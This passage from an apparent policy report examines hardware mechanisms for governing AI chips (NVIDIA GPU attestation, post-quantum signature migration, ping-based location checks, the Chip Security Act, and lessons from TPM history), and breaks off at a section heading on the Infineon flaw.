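Attestation has carried over to each new generation of NVIDIA data-centre GPU since Hopper, and NVIDIA has extended it from single chips to whole racks. NVIDIA has to maintain it by publishing new reference values whenever it releases firmware. The signature scheme is the hardest part to change because each chip's secret key is in its silicon. A large quantum computer could eventually make the current scheme unsafe.

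### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a regulator wants to check a GPU in someone else's data centre. NVIDIA describes the process in several documents, including *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* and *GPU Claims*:

1. When NVIDIA makes the GPU, it fuses a private signing key into the silicon. Software, firmware and the host server never see this key.
2. When the GPU starts, its root of trust lets it run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GPU also records measurements, which are fingerprints of its firmware and configuration.
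3. The regulator's software sends the GPU a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The GPU includes the nonce in its report, so nobody can present an old report as a new one.
4. The GPU signs the report, which also contains the measurements.
5. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the GPU's key back to NVIDIA.
6. The verifier asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
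7. The verifier downloads the reference values for the GPU's driver and its VBIOS (the firmware that starts the GPU), checks NVIDIA's signature on them, and compares them with the measurements.

If a Hopper GPU reports driver 550.90.07 and VBIOS 96.00.9F.00.01, the verifier needs the reference values for exactly those two versions. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the verifier can be NVIDIA's remote service or a program on the customer's machine.

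Passing attestation shows that the GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. The result also includes the GPU's model, its unique identity, and whether its debugging features are on. The current result format defines 31 claims about each GPU, but none describes what the GPU is running, so it passes whether it is training a frontier model, running a model for customers or idle.

### What a pass leaves open

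Attestation is usually a single check at startup. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the hardware prevents changes to the firmware until the next reset. An attestation result should therefore stay correct about the firmware until then, but the regulator would need a new one after every reset.

NVIDIA developed GPU attestation for confidential computing, a protected mode that keeps data and models secret from whoever runs the server. In this mode, the verifier checks evidence from the server's CPU as well as the GPU, and the customer's model stays encrypted until both pass. The CPU's evidence covers the virtual machine in which the job will run, so it can show which software the machine started with, but not everything that software does later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists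 this as an open research problem, since even with trustworthy system software, inspectors would still need a way to verify the workload's code and locate its models and data.

Another difference is that confidential computing protects an AI developer from the company that owns the servers, while a regulator needs protection from the developer. In one version, NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal, AI labs operate and verify the environment themselves.

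The training classifiers described earlier would need more than a check of NVIDIA's firmware. Rahman and Tajdari list three guarantees that the hardware would have to provide:

- **Protected readings:** the monitor must get its readings from a source that the operator can't alter, such as a protected part of the GPU's firmware.
- **A signed channel:** a key in the hardware must sign the readings on their way to the verifier, with a nonce so that the operator can't send old readings again.
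- **Verified monitoring code:** attestation must cover the monitoring program and its classifier, so that the operator can't substitute one that labels everything as inference.

Current GPUs have some of the parts needed for attestation, including a signing key and secure boot. But the signed report covers firmware and configuration, not readings such as power draw, so NVIDIA would have to extend it to include them.

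Protected mode may make monitoring harder. NVIDIA (2025) said in August that its profiling tools, which developers use to read detailed performance counters, didn't work in Hopper's eight-GPU protected mode. A GPU that starts in the mode for developer tools fails attestation. NVIDIA would therefore have to change the firmware before a compute meter based on those counters could give a verifier trustworthy counts with protection on. Petrie and Aarne found a similar conflict with add-on monitors, because confidential computing blocks other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory directly.

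Researchers showed in 2025 that physical access can defeat attestation on current server processors. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their protected modes. NVIDIA warned in its August 2025 release notes that Hopper's eight-GPU mode is vulnerable to a sophisticated attacker with physical or administrator access. A cloud customer who trusts the provider to guard the building may accept these limits, but they are much more serious under a treaty, where the building's owner is the party under inspection.

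### From one GPU to a whole rack

NVIDIA added security features to its GPUs over several generations. Volta GPUs could already check that nobody had tampered with their firmware. The Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions. Hopper was the first with a root of trust on the chip and a startup process that an outsider could verify.

The first protected mode on Hopper covered one GPU per virtual machine, which is too little for a large model. NVIDIA later released a mode that protects eight GPUs together. NVIDIA extended attestation to the four switches that connect them, but NVLink traffic between the GPUs stayed unencrypted.

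Blackwell has encryption circuits for NVLink, but customers couldn't use them at first. The August 2025 release notes still list only single-GPU protection for the B200, at least seven months after Blackwell chips first appeared in Epoch AI's sales data. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a company representative said that support would come in a later release, and a user then confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked with the 590 driver. NVIDIA could enable the feature with a software update because the circuits were already in the chips.

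The table shows the largest group of GPUs that each generation can protect together. A training run on 100,000 GPUs would consist of many such groups.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs |
| NVLink encryption in that group | No | Yes | Yes |
| Groups in a run with 100,000 GPUs | 12,500 | 12,500 | 1,389 |

The Rubin figure comes from the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that protects 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them as one system. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that NVIDIA announced this feature in January and that the racks are due in the second half of the year.

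A rack is harder to attest than a single GPU because the verifier has to check at least 108 processors, plus switches and network cards, and confirm that they all belong to the same machine. In a June conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) described this as a challenge and reported that companies implement attestation inconsistently and that standards for attestation policies have gaps. A regulator verifying a whole training run would face the same problem across more than a thousand racks.

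Many of the parts that connect racks support attestation. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the company's latest NVLink switch and several generations of its network hardware. These devices use SPDM, an industry standard for requesting measurements from a device, so a verifier doesn't need an entirely new method for each one.

Operators are more likely to leave protection on if it barely slows their workloads. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance with protection on. In its 14 tests of a large language model on Blackwell Ultra GPUs, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of 3.9%. That average is within the 5% loss that Petrie and Aarne would accept if regulations required it, although the loss exceeded 5% in four tests. All the tests were of inference, so they give little indication of how much a large training run would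 slow down.

### Accelerators from other makers

A verifier for NVIDIA's chips can't simply add another company's accelerators to its list, because each maker has its own keys, certificates and reference values. The makers' security features also differ. AMD says its MI350 accelerators support secure startup, attestation and encrypted traffic between GPUs. Google said in November 2025 that its Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models on TPUs in an environment that users' devices can verify. This helps Google's users, but Google designs the chips, runs the data centres and writes much of the software, so an outside regulator would still have to trust Google at nearly every step. Huawei researchers published a confidential-computing design for Ascend chips in 2024, but a published design is weaker evidence than a product in wide use.

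Intel's verification service is a partial exception to this division between makers, because it can combine evidence from an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU in one result. But Intel forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and if NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel doesn't issue a result.

### New firmware needs new reference values

Every new driver or VBIOS version can change a GPU's measurements, so NVIDIA has to publish matching reference values. A verifier without them can't distinguish a legitimate update from altered firmware. Operators can't always avoid updating, because in protected mode, NVIDIA's August 2025 release didn't support the compatibility features that normally let newer AI software run on an older driver.

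A repair can cause the same problem as an update. Some Hopper GPUs develop faulty memory channels, which NVIDIA can permanently switch off so that the rest of the chip keeps working. The repair changes the GPU's measurements, and NVIDIA warns that drivers older than 550.127.05 don't recognise the change as legitimate. A repaired GPU with an older driver can therefore fail attestation even though nobody has tampered with it. If NVIDIA had repaired 1% of the GPUs in a cluster of 100,000, up to 1,000 untampered GPUs could fail. Until the operator installs a newer driver, which fixes this, an inspector would have only NVIDIA's advisory to explain the failures.

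Racks add more reference values to maintain. In NVIDIA's GB200 switch system, the management controller, the switches and other components have separate measurements. The two switches share one set of reference values because they normally run the same firmware. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* notes that the switches can differ briefly while the operator updates them one at a time. A strict verifier might then report a violation during ordinary maintenance.

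NVIDIA can also withdraw approval of a driver or VBIOS version by revoking the certificate for its reference values. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to stop using such a version. Intel's SGX, a protected mode for CPUs, makes a finer distinction by reporting to the verifier that a processor is genuine but has outdated firmware. A regulator could add its own rules to NVIDIA's, such as accepting only firmware versions that include a compute meter.

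Nearly all of this depends on trusting one company, NVIDIA, which certifies the keys, writes and signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. Even a verifier on the customer's own machine uses those reference values. In the Rubin rack, NVIDIA also makes the CPUs, so the verifier no longer gets separate evidence from Intel or AMD.

A match with the reference values shows that a GPU runs the firmware NVIDIA released, but not that the firmware is free of mistakes or hidden functions. Petrie and Aarne point out that auditors may find it difficult to check for these on a proprietary chip, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes a lack of public specifications for NVIDIA's protected mode. Trusting NVIDIA may be enough for a domestic regulator in the US. China would have much less reason to trust the company under a treaty, and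 Baker and colleagues call untrusted suppliers a severe security challenge for on-chip verification.

### Signatures that an update can't replace

The H100's identity key uses ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. NVIDIA's attestation system also uses ECDSA to authenticate the reference values of a network card, as shown by a certificate reproduced on a wiki of the IETF, the organisation that develops internet standards.

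ECDSA is secure only if nobody can work out a private key from the matching public key. Ordinary computers can't do this in any useful amount of time, but a large enough quantum computer could. Its owner could then forge attestations that a verifier couldn't distinguish from real ones.

How easily NVIDIA could move to a new scheme depends on where it uses the signature:

| Purpose of the signature | Where the scheme or key is | How to replace it |
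|---|---|---|
| Signing a GPU's attestation | Fused into the GPU | New chip |
| Checking firmware at startup | Usually permanent startup code | New chip, in most cases |
| Signing reference values | NVIDIA's servers | New files and an updated verifier |

New firmware might let an existing GPU compute a different kind of signature. But the verifier would also need evidence that the new key belonged to that GPU, and that evidence would normally come from the old key. The older TPM standard for PCs had a similar weakness because it depended on particular algorithms, while its successor allows a choice of algorithms.

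The change would be especially difficult for Petrie's usage-allowance design. Each of its small security blocks has fewer than 40,000 transistors and, according to Ansari, checks licences with compact ECDSA circuitry. The US standards agency NIST recommends ML-DSA as the general-purpose replacement. At its highest security level, an ML-DSA signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 bytes for 384-bit ECDSA. Ordinary on-chip memory needs six transistors per bit, so storing one such ML-DSA signature would take about 222,000 transistors, more than five times as many as the whole block has. The blocks could share memory, but this would reduce the redundancy that Ansari considers the design's main strength.

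There is probably still time to replace the chips that matter most. In a 2024 draft, NIST proposed to stop allowing ECDSA after 2035. If chip makers began work on a new root of trust now, it would be widespread between 2030 and 2034, according to the estimates given earlier. Waiting is also less risky for attestation than for encryption, because someone can record encrypted data today and read it once they have a quantum computer, while a forged attestation is useful only if a verifier still accepts the old scheme. Signed records that inspectors keep for years, such as training logs, are an exception.

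NIST nevertheless advises organisations to start moving as soon as they can to post-quantum cryptography, meaning schemes designed to resist quantum computers. ML-DSA is based on mathematical structures called lattices, and a new method of attacking lattice problems could make it unsafe too. NIST has therefore standardised a backup, SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions instead. A chip maker that built in only ML-DSA would again depend on one scheme for the life of the chip.

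### What Caliptra and OpenTitan offer

Two open designs for a root of trust, Caliptra and OpenTitan, already include post-quantum signatures. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra, which chip makers can build into data-centre processors. Google and the non-profit lowRISC developed OpenTitan with other partners, and it can serve as a separate security chip or as part of a larger chip. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend designs like these for the flexHEG's checking processor.

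Caliptra's second version gives each chip two identities, one for ECDSA and one for ML-DSA, so a verifier can require both signatures during the transition to post-quantum cryptography. An attacker would then have to break both schemes to forge an attestation. To check firmware at startup, Caliptra can combine ECDSA with either ML-DSA or LMS, an older hash-based scheme. OpenTitan supports SLH-DSA, which is also hash-based, for the same purpose. Advances in attacking the lattice problems behind ML-DSA wouldn't affect LMS or SLH-DSA.

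The hash-based schemes are less convenient for attestation. An LMS key can safely sign only a limited number of messages, and the signer must never use the same part of the key twice. A manufacturer that signs a few firmware releases a year can keep track of this, but doing so is riskier for a GPU that signs a new report every day. SLH-DSA avoids this problem, but its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long and slow to produce. If lattice schemes were broken, Caliptra could still protect the firmware check with LMS, but its post-quantum identity for attestation would no longer be safe.

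Open designs also let outsiders inspect the logic, which could help states that don't trust each other. Inspectors would still have to confirm that a factory had built the published design and added nothing else. They could do this by comparing a scan of the finished chip with its design files, but Baker and colleagues list this check as an unsolved research problem. Neither Caliptra nor OpenTitan can replace the root of trust inside a GPU that a customer already owns.

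## Do location checks depend on what a chip is or does?

A ping-based location check depends little on a chip's design and hardly at all on its workload. It times a signed reply from the chip, so it works the same way for an H100 training a model in 16-bit and a Rubin GPU answering users in 4-bit. It should therefore remain valid longer than a compute meter or a training classifier as AI changes. The main difficulty is getting a reply, because some chips are offline, some have no suitable key or software, and a smuggler has no reason to cooperate.

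### From a reply time to a distance

The check has four steps:

1. A reference server at a known location sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the timer, and the verifier checks the signature to confirm which chip replied.
4. The verifier converts the time into a maximum distance, then repeats the test from other servers to narrow down the area.

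If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds and the signal travels *v* kilometres per millisecond, the chip's maximum distance from the server is:

d = v × t / 2

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km through glass fibre. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore means the chip is within about 1,500 km of the signal's sender, or within about 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre.

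The difference between the two figures can matter. The nearest part of China is a little under 1,100 km from Tokyo. If a chip answers a server in Tokyo in 10 milliseconds, the fibre figure rules out China and the speed-of-light figure doesn't. The fibre figure could also become outdated, since some newer cables carry light through hollow cores at nearly its full speed. A cautious verifier would use the speed-of-light figure and require a faster reply. A reply within 7 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,050 km even at the speed of light, and a chip in Tokyo should easily reply that quickly.

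Indirect cable routes, network congestion and the time the chip takes to sign its reply all make the chip seem farther away than it is. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply can also come from a nearby chip.

The formula contains no operation count, bit width or memory speed, and it is the same for training and inference. A workload could affect the result only by delaying the reply. If a busy chip took 2 milliseconds longer to sign, the maximum distance would grow by 300 km, but the verifier could send several pings and use the fastest reply. Changing the signature scheme would also have a small effect. The largest ML-DSA signature takes about 0.04 milliseconds to send over a 1-gigabit connection, which adds about 6 km, and signing might also take longer.

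*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that timing methods can locate a chip to within roughly 10 to 1,000 km. GPS is precise to within about 100 metres, but IAPS considers it too easy to falsify and notes that its signals may not reach inside a data centre. Enforcing export controls usually requires knowing only which country a chip is in, so timing methods are often precise enough.

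### What the check needs

| Requirement | What could make it fail | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| A key the chip can sign with | The chip has no key, or its signature scheme is no longer safe | Usually a new chip |
| Firmware or other software that answers | The owner never installs it, or an update breaks it | A software update |
| A network path | The site is offline | An inspection |
| Enough reference servers | The nearest server is too far away to rule out a restricted country | More servers |

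Only the key is built into the chip, and the chip's maker must certify it as it does for attestation. The servers belong to whoever runs the scheme, who can add or move them without changing the chips.

The network needs the most upkeep. IAPS expects a scheme's operator to revise its map of reference servers occasionally as global communication patterns change. A slower reply can also have more than one cause. If a chip in Singapore that usually answers a local server in 2 milliseconds starts taking 20, someone may have moved it, or the data centre may have changed its internet connection. Other servers can help distinguish the two. A worse connection usually slows replies to every server, while a chip moved closer to Hong Kong should answer a server there faster than before.

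IAPS separates two uses of location checks. The first, working out where a chip is without any prior information, still has several unsolved problems. The second is confirming that a chip is not in a restricted country, and IAPS thinks this capability is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

### Chips that don't answer

A ping can't reach a data centre with no outside connection, such as one that handles classified work. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports location checks, suggests on-site audits for such sites instead. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another possibility, in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm to each other that they are still there. This shows that the systems are together but not where they are, so an inspector would still have to establish the location of at least one.

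Chips sold before a scheme begins are a larger gap. Software can add the check to an accelerator that already has a suitable key, but only if the owner installs it. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) described NVIDIA's new location feature as an optional software update that would use the GPUs' confidential-computing features. Ampere chips lack Hopper's on-chip root of trust, so they will probably stay outside the scheme however good the software becomes.

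A missing reply can still be informative if a regulator has a list of the chips that should respond. IAPS suggests investigating chips that never report or suddenly stop reporting. Suppose the list contains 1 million exported chips, of which 1,000 have been smuggled and don't reply. If 1% of the others also fail to reply in a given month because they are broken, in storage or switched off, about 11,000 chips will be missing replies, and only about one in 11 of them will have been smuggled.

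Grouping the chips by buyer makes the signal much clearer. If all 1,000 smuggled chips came from one order of 2,000, about half of that order would not respond, compared with 1% of a normal order. IAPS expects that regulators conducting investigations will prefer to monitor groups of chips with the same buyer or shipping company.

Each maker's chips need their own keys and software, but the distance calculation is the same for all of them, so one network of reference servers could check NVIDIA, AMD and Google chips. Google may already have much of what it needs. Two people with direct knowledge of its operations said it tracks the location of its own AI chips for security, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Google did not comment. Because Google owns the data centres, the reported tracking is not evidence that a check would work on chips in someone else's data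 centre.

### Cost and usefulness

IAPS estimated that a software-only check would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is at most $10 per chip if spread over 100,000 accelerators. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the software would add at most $100 to the price of a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is more cautious. It concludes that the US could deploy location verification at "a feasible but non-trivial cost" and that the checks would give investigators leads and impose costs on smugglers. It also finds significant shortcomings, which it says have received too little attention.

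CSET compared several methods for their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found ping-based checks and physical inspections the most feasible. It judged pings more robust than other ways of locating a chip remotely, and than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail in chips for examination. Pings also become cheaper relative to inspections as the number of chips grows. CSET still recommends using both, with pings to find suspicious cases and inspectors to investigate them.

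The two assessments are compatible because IAPS priced a software check, while CSET's recommended system also needs inspectors and an organisation that tracks where every chip is supposed to be. That organisation would stay responsible for a chip even after several resales, which matters because chips may stay in use for many years. CSET suggests BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties for this role.

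NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the largest known deployment of location software for customers' chips. The 2025 version was voluntary, but NVIDIA has gradually made the software less optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the company made joining a monitoring programme a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in that region. Its requirement of 30 November 2026 extends to newer cloud providers everywhere outside the US.

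Fleet Intelligence covers only about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips, by Epoch AI's count. Those chips belong to customers who agreed to install the software, so they are probably not the ones most likely to be smuggled. NVIDIA says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, which fits CSET's advice to combine remote checks with inspections.

NVIDIA runs Fleet Intelligence itself, whereas CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, because a company that sells the chips has a conflict of interest if its own system shows that a good customer has diverted them. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), NVIDIA's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the software helps to detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling."

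In *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer argues that tracking chips would impose major costs on trusted American companies and create new vulnerabilities. Hoefer prefers better vetting of customers, closer oversight of resellers, more monitoring of cloud services and more diplomacy with allies. Most of these would be useful with or without location checks. But vetting, for example, happens before a sale, so it can't show whether the buyer later moves the chips.

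### Recognising a chip without its key

Tee and Happel's 2026 workshop paper, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, proposes identifying each GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a signing key. They worry that someone with physical access to a chip might obtain its key, so that a valid signature would no longer prove which chip had replied. In small-scale tests, their prototype recognised GPUs it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy.

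This result shows that the idea can work, but it is little evidence of how well it would work on hundreds of thousands of chips. A test with 20 GPUs, for example, compares only 190 pairs, so it could easily produce a perfect score even if the method confused one pair in 10,000. With that error rate, a regulator who searched a registry of 1 million chips for a match would get about 100 wrong ones. Comparing a chip only with the record it is supposed to match would be much safer, because a substitute would pass once in 10,000 attempts.

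Fingerprints could also make a location check depend more on the chip. A key stays the same for the chip's life, while a physical measurement might drift as the chip ages or change with its temperature, firmware or workload. Someone would have to test the method on every new chip generation and record each chip's fingerprint before relying on the check. If fingerprints prove stable, they might help with older accelerators that have no suitable key, although those chips would still need software to take the measurement and a network connection to send it.

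### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering a bill that would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group of representatives introduced a House version six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 in March 2026.

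The committee's version would require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The definition, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), includes software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms. The bill lists about four options, including ping-based checks, on-site audits and, according to Newsroom America, attestations (companies' own statements about their chips). The Department of Commerce would decide which to require. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, companies would also have to tell the department if a chip turned up somewhere other than the location in its licence application.

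Rehman, who has no legal background, criticises two details of the bill. It calls for "periodic" audits, which don't have to be random or at short notice the way nuclear inspections are. It also gives the department up to a year to introduce the requirement, longer than the original bill allowed.

By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law. It was not yet law as of 5 December,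 and its final wording could differ from the March version.

Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills, also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres, which a location check can't detect.

### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the SIA and other industry groups had already written to the House committee in July, asking for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation.

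Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says NVIDIA told him something different in private. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 12 November 2026, that when technical safeguards came up, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, NVIDIA never put this in writing. The company did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

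Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody has independently confirmed the conversation. But his account is plausible, because NVIDIA has said something similar in public. CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop," and says working prototypes already exist on H100s. NVIDIA announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement 18 days after Foster's interview appeared.

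The basic check is therefore better described as untested than infeasible, since nobody has shown that location checks work reliably across millions of chips whose owners may not want to be found. The trade groups want companies to validate the technology at global scale before the law takes effect. CAIS Action Fund objects that this is circular, because companies that oppose deploying the checks can't also provide the evidence from deploying them. A gradual rollout would avoid this problem. CSET recommends something similar, in which BIS would first let each company choose its own method, then decide after a test period whether to require a particular one.

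Some opposition is about trust rather than feasibility. Transformer reports that NVIDIA worries about losing overseas customers who associate tracking with back doors, even though a timing check doesn't need a back door.

### Does the bill leave room for later methods?

The March version requires "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but it does not prescribe one method, and almost any technology could in principle provide that verification. Congress would not have to amend the definition if a better timing protocol or a new signature scheme appeared, so it is more durable than the 2022 export limit on link speed.

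The wording is less flexible about timing. The text that Rehman quotes requires the department to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment." Read literally, this limits the first requirement to technology that exists when the bill becomes law. GPU fingerprinting, which has only small-scale results, would probably not qualify. If the Act became law in December 2026, the department would have until December 2027 to introduce the requirement. That is far too soon for a feature that needs new silicon, so the remaining options are software, firmware and inspections. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists methods that governments could introduce in about a year, so the deadline looks realistic for at least some of them.

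Stronger mechanisms might come later. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the 2025 draft postponed more invasive features, such as slowing a chip down remotely, until after a feasibility study and a review of the first requirement. It also notes that the draft didn't specify how companies should verify a chip's location if its protected mode had been compromised. This is a practical concern for any scheme that relies on confidential computing, as NVIDIA's did when Reuters first described it.

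The criteria for which chips need location checks may go out of date sooner than the method of checking. The Act applies to advanced chips under export control, which BIS identifies partly by their Total Processing Performance, a measure that depends on number formats. The ping works on any chip that can sign a reply, but a change in how BIS rates 4-bit arithmetic could determine whether a particular chip has to respond to one.

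## What does the history of TPMs and HSMs show about security hardware that must last?

Security hardware can stay useful for decades if its job is narrow, but replacing an algorithm or a device takes years. The best evidence comes from TPMs and HSMs. A TPM, or trusted platform module, is a small security chip or firmware function in most PCs that stores keys and records which software the PC has loaded. An HSM, or hardware security module, is a tamper-protected device where banks, governments and internet companies keep their most important keys.

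The record of TPMs and HSMs is encouraging for attestation, which relies on the same basic operations of hashing and signing. It is much weaker evidence that compute meters will last, or that a mechanism will hold up when its owner wants it to fail.

### Sixteen years to replace a hash function

The industry consortium now called the Trusted Computing Group published the first mass-market TPM specification, version 1.1b, in 2002. TPM 1.2 followed in 2003 and was the standard for about 15 years, according to *A Brief Reflection on Trusted Platform Module Support* (Pirker and Haas, 2024).

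TPM 1.2 used the hash function SHA-1 throughout. A hash function is secure only if nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. With SHA-1, finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2⁸⁰ calculations. *A Practical Guide to TPM 2.0* (Arthur and Challener, 2015) reports that an attack published in 2005 reduced this to 2⁶³, making the task about 130,000 times easier.

The Trusted Computing Group redesigned the TPM's data structures to work with different algorithms, because too much of the specification depended on SHA-1 to just substitute another hash function. One difficulty was that a TPM uses hashes to protect its own reports, including any report of which hash function it used. If someone broke that function, a verifier couldn't trust the report. The designers solved this by putting tags throughout the data to identify the hash algorithm. Trusted Computing Group's *How the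 TPM will protect computing devices over the next 25 years* calls the result "algorithm agility."

Individual chips offer less of this flexibility than the specification allows, because manufacturers usually include only a few of the permitted hash functions. A PC may therefore still need new hardware or firmware if its TPM lacks the hash function that a verifier requires.

| Year | Event | Years since the attack |
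|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Researchers publish the attack on SHA-1 | 0 |
| 2013 | The Trusted Computing Group publishes TPM 2.0 | 8 |
| 2015 | TPM 2.0 becomes an international standard | 10 |
| 2021 | Microsoft releases Windows 11, which requires TPM 2.0 | 16 |
| 2025 | Microsoft ends standard support for Windows 10 | 20 |

A new accelerator feature should spread faster than TPM 2.0 did, because frontier developers replace their chips sooner than most people replace their PCs. The eight years it took to produce the TPM 2.0 specification are a more worrying precedent, because several companies would also have to agree on the design of a treaty mechanism, and so would governments.

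Even new PCs can have TPMs that follow old versions of the standard. Pirker and Haas checked seven physical computers they had available, and none used the latest published revision, 1.59, which Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) dates to November 2019. One PC had a 13th-generation Intel processor, from a line launched in 2022, but its TPM still followed revision 1.38. The TPM ran on a supporting chip that Intel had originally released for the previous generation of processors.

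Two PCs with the same revision could also differ. The Trusted Computing Group has published ten sets of corrections to revision 1.38. Of two PCs with 10th-generation Intel processors, one had the corrections from January 2018 and the other had those from October 2019. Pirker and Haas didn't know how much these differences matter in practice, but a regulator who required "TPM 2.0," or an equivalent standard for accelerators, would still get a range of slightly different devices.

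### How a TPM records what a PC has loaded

A TPM keeps its record in a few special registers, each holding one hash. The process starts when someone turns on the PC:

1. A small piece of startup code hashes the BIOS, the firmware that prepares the PC to load its operating system, and sends this measurement to the TPM.
2. The TPM joins the measurement to the register's current value, hashes the two together and stores the result as the new value.
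3. The BIOS measures the next program before running it, and that program does the same for the one after it.
4. If an outside verifier wants to check the PC, it sends a nonce, and the TPM signs the nonce together with the register values.

The second step, which Arthur and Challener call "extend," is:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

If the PC loads program A and then program B, the register holds a different value than if the PC loads B first. A program that runs later can add to the record but can't remove an earlier entry. The register also stays the same size, 32 bytes with the common hash function SHA-256, however much software the PC loads. A TPM from 2015 can therefore record an operating system from 2026 without more memory.

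An ordinary BIOS update changes the TPM's record because the new BIOS has a different hash. The record shows that the code changed, but not whether the manufacturer fixed a bug or an intruder added malicious code.

On a single PC, the owner can deal with this. BitLocker, Windows' disk-encryption feature, can make the TPM release a key only if the PC started with the expected software. After a BIOS update, the owner may have to type in a recovery key. The owner can also suspend this protection before the update and resume it afterwards, so that BitLocker accepts the new values.

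A remote verifier needs a list of the values it should accept. Consider a company with 10 models of PC, two BIOS versions in use on each, and three versions of the program that loads the operating system. If a TPM recorded everything in one register, the list would need 60 values. TPMs use separate registers for different kinds of software, which reduces the list to 20 values for the BIOS and three for the loader. But someone still has to collect these values from each manufacturer and add new ones with every update.

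### Why remote attestation stayed rare

Manufacturers put early TPMs into billions of devices, according to an article by Trusted Computing Group members in Intelligent CISO. Few applications used them. In 2015, Arthur and Challener called TPMs nearly ubiquitous but mostly invisible to users, because there had been no compelling applications. Nine years later, Pirker and Haas still found that few applications used TPM 2.0. Their well-known examples are disk encryption on Windows and Linux, where the TPM serves the PC's owner and no outside verifier is needed.

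Part of the problem was that TPMs were hard to program. Software written for one manufacturer's TPM 1.2 might not work with another's, even though both followed the same specification. One widely available open-source library needed a special case for one manufacturer's TPM to work out how many registers it had. In 2009, six years after publishing TPM 1.2, the Trusted Computing Group started a certification programme to check that products followed the specification.

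The lack of complete lists of correct values was probably a bigger obstacle to remote attestation. One company may assemble the PC, another may write much of its BIOS and a third may supply the operating system, and none of them is responsible for keeping a complete list. Most owners also gain little from proving to a stranger what their PC has loaded, so they have little reason to demand such a list.

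NVIDIA's GPUs avoid the PC's problem because a verifier can get a complete list of reference values from NVIDIA itself. The problem would return if inspectors also wanted to attest the software that trains a model, because a developer might change that software every day and nobody outside the developer's company would have a list of correct versions.

Attestation also must not disrupt the computer's normal work. AMD put a TPM function into the firmware of its Ryzen processors, and it briefly froze the whole system on some PCs. Users reported the problem in mid-2021, and AMD provided a fix around the second quarter of 2022. A similar fault in an accelerator could interrupt a training run on thousands of chips, which would give the chips' owner a good argument for turning the feature off.

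### Repairing the Infineon flaw

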